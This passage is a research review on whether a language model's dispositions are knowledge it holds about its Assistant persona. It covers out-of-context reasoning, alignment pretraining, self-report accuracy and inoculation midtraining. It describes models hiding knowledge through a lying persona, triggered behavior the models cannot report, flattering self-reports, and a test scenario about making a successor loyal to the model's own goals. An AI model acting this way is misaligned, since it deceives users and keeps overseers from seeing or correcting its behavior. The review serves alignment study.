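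The reply to the objection therefore succeeds only in part. A model may well learn who the Assistant is in the same way it learns who Napoleon was, and store both in the same format. That would be a strong reason to deny a difference in kind on two of the four tests. But what the model has learned about the Assistant also functions as an intention, unlike what it has learned about Napoleon.

### Agency and habits outside the persona

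All of this assumes that a chat model is still predicting what the Assistant would write. Marks and colleagues are unsure how far that is true and describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other end, it is like the "masked shoggoth" of a popular internet meme, an alien creature that plays the Assistant only as long as that serves its own goals. In between, a simple routing mechanism might switch between characters. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged could change character whenever a user seemed bored, even if none of the characters cared about engagement.

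One of their experiments suggests that post-training does more than determine which persona replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to set a puzzle about dice if a coin landed heads, or ask for a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, Claude favored whichever outcome led to the task it usually prefers. The pretrained model underlying Claude typically stayed near 50%.

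A pure text predictor should give heads and tails equal probability for a fair coin, and the user reported the toss. So the Assistant's preferences had changed a prediction about something other than the Assistant, as wishful thinking does in people. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, the model may have learned to write stories that turn out the way the Assistant would like, or the network may have acquired preferences itself. Each is incompatible with a strict version of the theory, which says that the finished model is still a pure text predictor and that post-training only changed its estimate of the Assistant.

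Some habits don't seem to belong to any character. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, told the user that the sum was incorrect, then apologized and said it was correct. The model appears to have a strong habit of answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. Marks and colleagues guess that it represents the Assistant both as knowledgeable and as someone who says no to such questions, and can't combine the two convincingly. This guess preserves the theory, but if saying no to simple sums can be a character trait, so can any other habit, and the theory no longer rules anything out.

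Reinforcement learning is a plausible source of such habits, because it rewards replies for their results, whether or not they suit a believable character. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. With a reward $r$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best achievable model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Like the calculation about insecure code, this formula multiplies the starting probability by a measure of the evidence. If $\beta$ is 1 and one reply earns 0.01 more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by about 1%. If $\beta$ is 0.001, a value that developers have used, that relative probability is multiplied by about 22,000. A habit that raises the reward slightly could then become dominant even if it was very improbable for every character the model had learned. Actual training stops long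 before it reaches this optimum, so the formula indicates the direction of the pressure better than its size.

Goal-directed behavior doesn't require characters. Networks trained from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without imitating human games. Marks and colleagues expect language models to be different, because a pretrained model can already simulate people who pursue goals, and reusing this ability is easier than building a new one. Their impression, which is not based on a measurement, is that the theory did not become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased the amount of post-training. Anthropic is less confident that the theory will still hold for models with longer and more intensive post-training.

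If a model can switch characters, it is also harder to tell missing knowledge from a tendency to hide it. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that has learned two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a version of Alice who lies about the Games, which would be a dishonest disposition. Or it might switch to Bob, who doesn't know about the Games, whenever they come up. The replies would be the same, and in both cases the network would still contain the facts. A probe trained to detect lying characters might detect Alice but not Bob, and an unlearning test based only on the answers would count both cases as successes.

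## Whether learning statements changes behavior, and the reverse

If a model's dispositions are things it has learned about the Assistant, then teaching it a new statement about the Assistant should change what it does. If facts and dispositions were separate, the model would learn to repeat the statement but act as before. Researchers can test this by training a model on declarative documents, which describe a behavior, without demonstrations of it. They then give the model a prompt that doesn't contain the description. If the model still behaves as described, it is using information from its training data that isn't in its prompt, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. The reverse test is to train a model only on demonstrations and ask it to describe what it does.

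### Descriptions of a chatbot

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots and wrote a description of each. For example, Pangolin answers every question in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark gives the international calling code of any country the user names. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the descriptions but showed it none of the chatbots' replies. Each test prompt named a chatbot and asked it a question in English, and the model had to reply without writing out any reasoning first. For Pangolin, a reply in German counted as correct.

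After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model got at most 6% of the replies right, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 rewordings, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. Varied wording also helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models use the biographies they had memorized. So training on a statement about behavior may fail to change a model's behavior for the same reason that a model may fail to answer a question about a fact it has stored.

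The 17% is an average over seven tasks, and a model that did one of them perfectly and failed the rest would score 14%. The result shows that descriptions can change behavior, but not that they usually do. Larger models did better in both the GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-1 families. Even the smallest models learned to state a chatbot's task when asked new questions, but they were worse at performing it. Some of this gap comes from a lack of skill, since smaller models also did worse when the description was in the prompt.

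A harder version required the model to combine two statements. Some documents said that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and others said that Pangolin answers in German, but none mentioned both the company and German. The prompts then asked for a reply from Latent's assistant. Across all seven chatbots, the best model got only 9% of these replies right. But with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models usually answered in German when they should have, which is hard to explain unless they had connected the two statements.

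In all these tests the model wrote a reply for a named character, much as it might write a line for Napoleon. Another experiment shows how knowledge about a character can turn into a habit. Berglund and colleagues took LLaMA-7B models that had trained on the descriptions and gave them further training by reinforcement learning. The prompt named Pangolin and asked in English for a film review, and the reward for a review $y$ was

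$$R(y) = \mathrm{sentiment}(y) + 10\cdot \mathrm{is\_german}(y)$$

The sentiment score runs from 0 to 1, and the last term is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. A German review therefore gets a much higher reward than a cheerful one, but the reward can reinforce German only after the model has written some. Descriptions of Pangolin made up less than 10% of the training data, and the control models were trained on the rest.

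The control models never learned to answer in German, and their reward leveled off at about 0.95. After 500 training steps, the models that had trained on the descriptions answered in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16, with 8.8 from German and only about 0.36 from sentiment. These figures are averages over 50 runs, and the two groups differed only in whether they trained on the descriptions, so this is the cleanest evidence that learning a statement can change what a model later comes to do.

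After reinforcement learning, the models tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. Answering in German had at first depended on a fact about one chatbot's name, but reinforcement learning made that fact unnecessary, much as a learner in ACT-R stops consulting the worked example. The same behavior can therefore depend on a stored fact at one stage of training and not at a later one.

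### Descriptions of AI in pretraining data

Pangolin was new to the models, but ordinary pretraining text already contains a great deal about AI systems, from science fiction to research on how they might go wrong. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text influences how a model acts as an AI assistant. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. For two more, they added synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the data. The AIs behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

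The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles and similar sources, and generated synthetic documents about situations like those in the questions. They based the other 1,503 on textbooks and generated no documents for them.

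| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

With two options, a model that chose at random would score 50%. The documents about badly behaved AIs therefore moved the model from a slight preference for the aligned action to roughly random choice, and they had no effect on the textbook questions. The fall to 9% is much stronger evidence, because random choice can't explain it and it carried over to questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

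Part of the effect survived post-training. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. The researchers suggest that learning about a behavior early may make it easier for later training to target. If so, training on descriptions of a behavior can make it more likely at first but easier to remove later.

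The synthetic documents included stories and plot summaries in which an AI makes a choice, so they showed behavior as well as describing it. Answering the test is also close to making a statement. Tice and colleagues say the test measures how the model predicts an AI assistant will behave. A model that had only learned that AI assistants behave well would pass, but might still act differently in a long task with real tools.

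### Models that describe their own habits

Jan Betley and others (2025) tested the reverse, whether training a model to behave in a certain way changes how it describes itself. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they fine-tuned models to make choices that followed a pattern, such as always taking the riskier option. When they asked a model to describe its predisposition when deciding between lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". The training examples didn't label either option as risky, so the model could not have copied the description from them.

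In later work by Plunkett and others, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for the options' attributes. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing their own choices. This result is harder to dismiss than the lottery result because the weights were random, so general knowledge about how people or AI systems decide would not have helped the models report them.

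*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, a very small change to the network, was enough to give a model the ability to describe its own learned behavior. Such an adapter has the same form as a ROME edit, with one key and one value. Adding a single steering vector to the activations recovered the full effect on behavior. These vectors were specific to one domain, so the models had not gained a general ability to describe themselves.

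### One vector for choosing and describing

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for what such fine-tuning changes (this is a different Wang again). They repeated the risk experiment on Gemma 3 12B, a model from Google, and found that a LoRA adapter on one MLP matrix worked as well as adapters on every layer. If $W$ is the original matrix, the adapter adds $BAx$ to its output $Wx$, and the researchers found that

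$$BAx \approx s(x)\,v$$

Here $v$ is a fixed vector and $s(x)$ is a number. The adapter could add vectors in up to 64 independent directions. But when the researchers compared the vectors it added at 40 token positions, half of them in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, they nearly always lay along the same line. Fine-tuning had in effect given the model a steering vector. The comparison ignored the vectors' length and sign, so $s(x)$ could still differ between tokens.

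In a model that had learned to choose safely, the words closest to $v$ included "cautious" and "lowering", but also "clarinet", which has no obvious connection to risk. The researchers also trained steering vectors directly, without an adapter, and the models described their attitude to risk at least as well as they did with one. They propose that the model already represents the concept of risk, and that training finds a vector that activates it. The vector then affects every task that uses the concept, including choosing a lottery and describing oneself.

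On this account, one shift produces both the model's choices and its description of itself. The model doesn't infer its attitude from its past choices, or store the sentence "I am risk-seeking" and act on it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* instead interprets the same kind of result as a sign that models' awareness of their tendencies comes at least partly from introspection. It would help to ask the steered model about other people. If it describes everyone as a risk-taker, the vector has only made the idea of risk more prominent, but if it describes only itself that way, something must connect the trait to the model specifically.

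Another of the tasks is closer to learning a fact. The model was trained on distances and directions between real cities and a city with a codename such as "City 12345", and then had to identify the city. Wang and colleagues trained a steering vector for this task and added it only at the codename's tokens, whereas in the risk task they added it at the last token before every answer. In key-value terms, the city has a narrow key and the attitude to risk has a wide one, but both values are single vectors. This supports the idea that facts and dispositions can share a format and differ in the width of the key. However, the researchers chose where to add the vectors, so the result shows that this arrangement is sufficient but doesn't show that ordinary training produces it.

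A model can also acquire a tendency that it can't describe. Wang and colleagues trained models to choose riskily when the prompt contained a trigger and safely otherwise. The models did this almost perfectly but did poorly when asked whether they had such a trigger. Even a steering vector that was the same for every prompt could produce the conditional behavior. The vector seems to work through attention, because the trigger lost its effect when the researchers restored the original attention queries at the last token in all later layers.

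None of these tasks trained a model on descriptions of behavior, so they don't directly explain Pangolin. A constant vector pushing the model toward German is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same model also learned about six other chatbots, and the vector would have made Aardvark speak German too. The model more likely retrieves something when it processes the name "Pangolin", as it does when it recalls a fact about a tower. A constant vector becomes a plausible explanation after reinforcement learning, when German had spread to other chatbots. So out-of-context reasoning probably includes both inference from stored facts and behavioral shifts that training produces directly, and a change in behavior is not enough to tell them apart.

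### Self-reports in stronger models

The tendencies in these experiments were new, narrow and strongly trained. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) instead asked models about tendencies they already had. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine evaluations of behaviors such as flattery, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. In the flattery test, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objected. They then asked the model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with its behavior.

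| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown the test questions and asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the test questions and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the test questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
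| The average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

Answers to questions about "you" predicted a model's behavior no better than answers to questions about AI agents in general. The models' knowledge of their own behavior therefore seems to be mostly general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. The strongest models were better than smaller ones at predicting how assistants in general behave, but their reports about themselves were no more accurate.

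A correlation measures whether a model can predict in which situations it misbehaves more. A model could correctly report that it flatters people and still score zero because it can't predict in which subjects it does so most. Some models gave the same answer every time, which also counts as zero. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, predicted that it would never give in to the user in any subject. The models also got the overall level wrong. On harmful behaviors, they gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent.

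This is a difficulty for the view that a disposition is something the model has learned about the Assistant. If that knowledge drives the model's behavior and the model can report it, a question about "you" should have an advantage. A defender could reply that the knowledge is hard to put into words, or that the model has also learned to describe the Assistant favorably. The flattering reports give the second reply some support, but if either is right, researchers can't find out what the model has learned about the Assistant just by asking it.

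Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of their own behavior. The models got better at predicting the recorded behavior, but the training also changed that behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. Even training meant to teach a model facts about its dispositions can therefore change those dispositions.

### Recognizing a persona from its replies

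Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) combined the two directions in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on questions and answers about three chatbots: Pangolin; Albatross, which in this version gives only wrong yes-or-no answers; and a new one, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. This training included no examples of the chatbots' replies. The researchers then put a few German replies into a conversation as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name and how it behaves.

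GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time when the conversation contained no earlier replies, and at least 84% of the time after one or more replies in German. This was the only success across three chatbots and two models. After replies full of vowels, GPT-4o called itself Axolotl less often than it did without them, and GPT-4o mini didn't reliably identify any of the three chatbots.

Imran and colleagues offer two explanations for the success. The model might infer the description "responds in German" from the German replies, then the name from the description. Or the replies, the description and the name might simply have become close together in its activations. To distinguish these, they suggest asking the model which chatbot would *not* have written the replies. A model that reasons in steps could answer, while one relying on association would just give the same name again.

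Their other experiment tested whether a description makes a behavior easier to learn. They trained GPT-4o to act like Axolotl over seven rounds, each using replies with a higher share of words that begin with a vowel. A model that already had the descriptions reached about 50% after four rounds, while a model without them needed all seven. GPT-4o mini showed no such difference.

The timing only partly supports the explanation that the model learned faster because it had inferred that it was supposed to be Axolotl. The model used Axolotl's name most in the second round, but the behavior rose sharply in the fourth, when the model was using the name less. From the sixth round on, it called itself Axolotl less often than before any of this training. As with Pangolin, the behavior outlasted its connection with the description. The control is also weaker than Berglund and colleagues', because the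 comparison model had no fine-tuning on descriptions, so some of the difference could come from the extra training rather than from what the descriptions said.

### Describing a behavior and showing it

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, compared how well statements and examples change behavior when used in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. They introduced a new word for a special "quarantine" mode and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about it. According to the documents, AIs misbehave in this mode so that researchers can study them, and behave well outside it. The team then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice about health, money and extreme sports, with an instruction saying that it was in quarantine mode, and tested it without that instruction. The method resembles inoculation prompting,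 except that the model must first learn why the instruction excuses the behavior.

Outside the mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had received the same instructions without the documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, the figures were 17% and 41%. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, the dangerous advice was in German, and the habit of answering in German carried over outside the mode. So the documents restricted the tendency to give risky advice much more than the tendency to answer in German, although the model learned both from the same replies.

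Most of these documents contained transcripts of an AI misbehaving, with comments on why it did so. For comparison, the researchers trained another version on abstracts, explainers and similar texts meant only to describe the behavior. Training on these texts also reduced misalignment, but less than training on the transcripts did.

However, both versions trained on 300 million tokens, while the descriptions came to 140.1 million and the transcripts to 261.8 million. Training therefore repeated each description about 2.1 times on average, and each transcript only about 1.1 times. Since Pangolin succeeded only with varied wording, the descriptions' smaller size and greater repetition may explain part of the result. The transcripts also stated the rule in their comments, so they included description as well as examples. It is safer to conclude that adding examples to descriptions helps than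 that a model learns better from examples alone. The experiment also measured learning indirectly, since the models succeeded by limiting a later habit rather than by doing what the documents described.

The models also learned the rule imprecisely. Telling a model it was in "sandbox mode", without using the new word, raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 38%. Documents about harmless modes, such as one in which the AI relates every question to baking, also reduced misalignment, but by less. So part of the effect didn't depend on what the documents said about unsafe behavior.

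More text didn't always help. In a separate series of models, risky advice was least frequent, at 26%, with 300 million tokens of documents, and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that with so many examples the model may learn the bad behavior and ignore the condition attached to it. Zhang and colleagues' model similarly kept naming the capital of Andoria after the words "is not". Results also didn't improve steadily with model size. The method didn't work consistently in a model with 30 billion parameters and had mixed results in one with 550 billion.

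### Stating a strategy and carrying it out

A model may also be able to state what to do but not do it. Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, gave two OpenAI models problems about rival firms that choose locations and prices. In three of the problems, the model had to find the right principle and use it to work out something hidden, such as a competitor's costs. Each model gave 27 answers to these three problems under each of five kinds of prompt. Another model judged separately whether each answer identified the principle and whether the answer applied it correctly.

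With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1-mini identified the principle in 8 of 27 answers (30%) and applied it correctly in none. Across all five kinds of prompt, it succeeded once in 135 attempts. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, identified the principle in 10 answers and applied it correctly in 5. When prompted to state the principles, make predictions and only then decide, it identified the principle in 7 answers and applied it correctly in 7. Singh concludes that the gap between identifying the principle and applying it had closed completely.

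That conclusion is too strong. The judge also recorded a gap between stating and applying in 4 of those 27 answers. If these answers stated the principle but failed to apply it, only 3 answers did both, and 4 others reached the right result without stating it. The two totals also became equal partly because GPT-5-mini identified the principle less often than before. Still, the number of answers with a gap fell from 8 to 4, so the prompt may have helped the model use what it could state. Both models are smaller and older than GPT-5.5, and the experiment can't show whether stronger models have the same difficulty.

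This is a gap between a fact and a skill, not between a fact and a disposition. Nothing suggests that GPT-4.1-mini could work out the competitor's costs but tended not to. Pangolin was the opposite case, because GPT-3 could already write German and the description only had to specify when to do so. There is therefore much better evidence that a learned statement can direct an ability the model already has than that it can supply a missing one. It may sometimes supply one, since some of the documents that influenced answers about slopes in Ruis and colleagues' study simply gave the equation. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a tougher test would use tasks with no examples in the pretraining data. For instance, one could train a model on a description of an invented language's grammar and test whether it can write the language.
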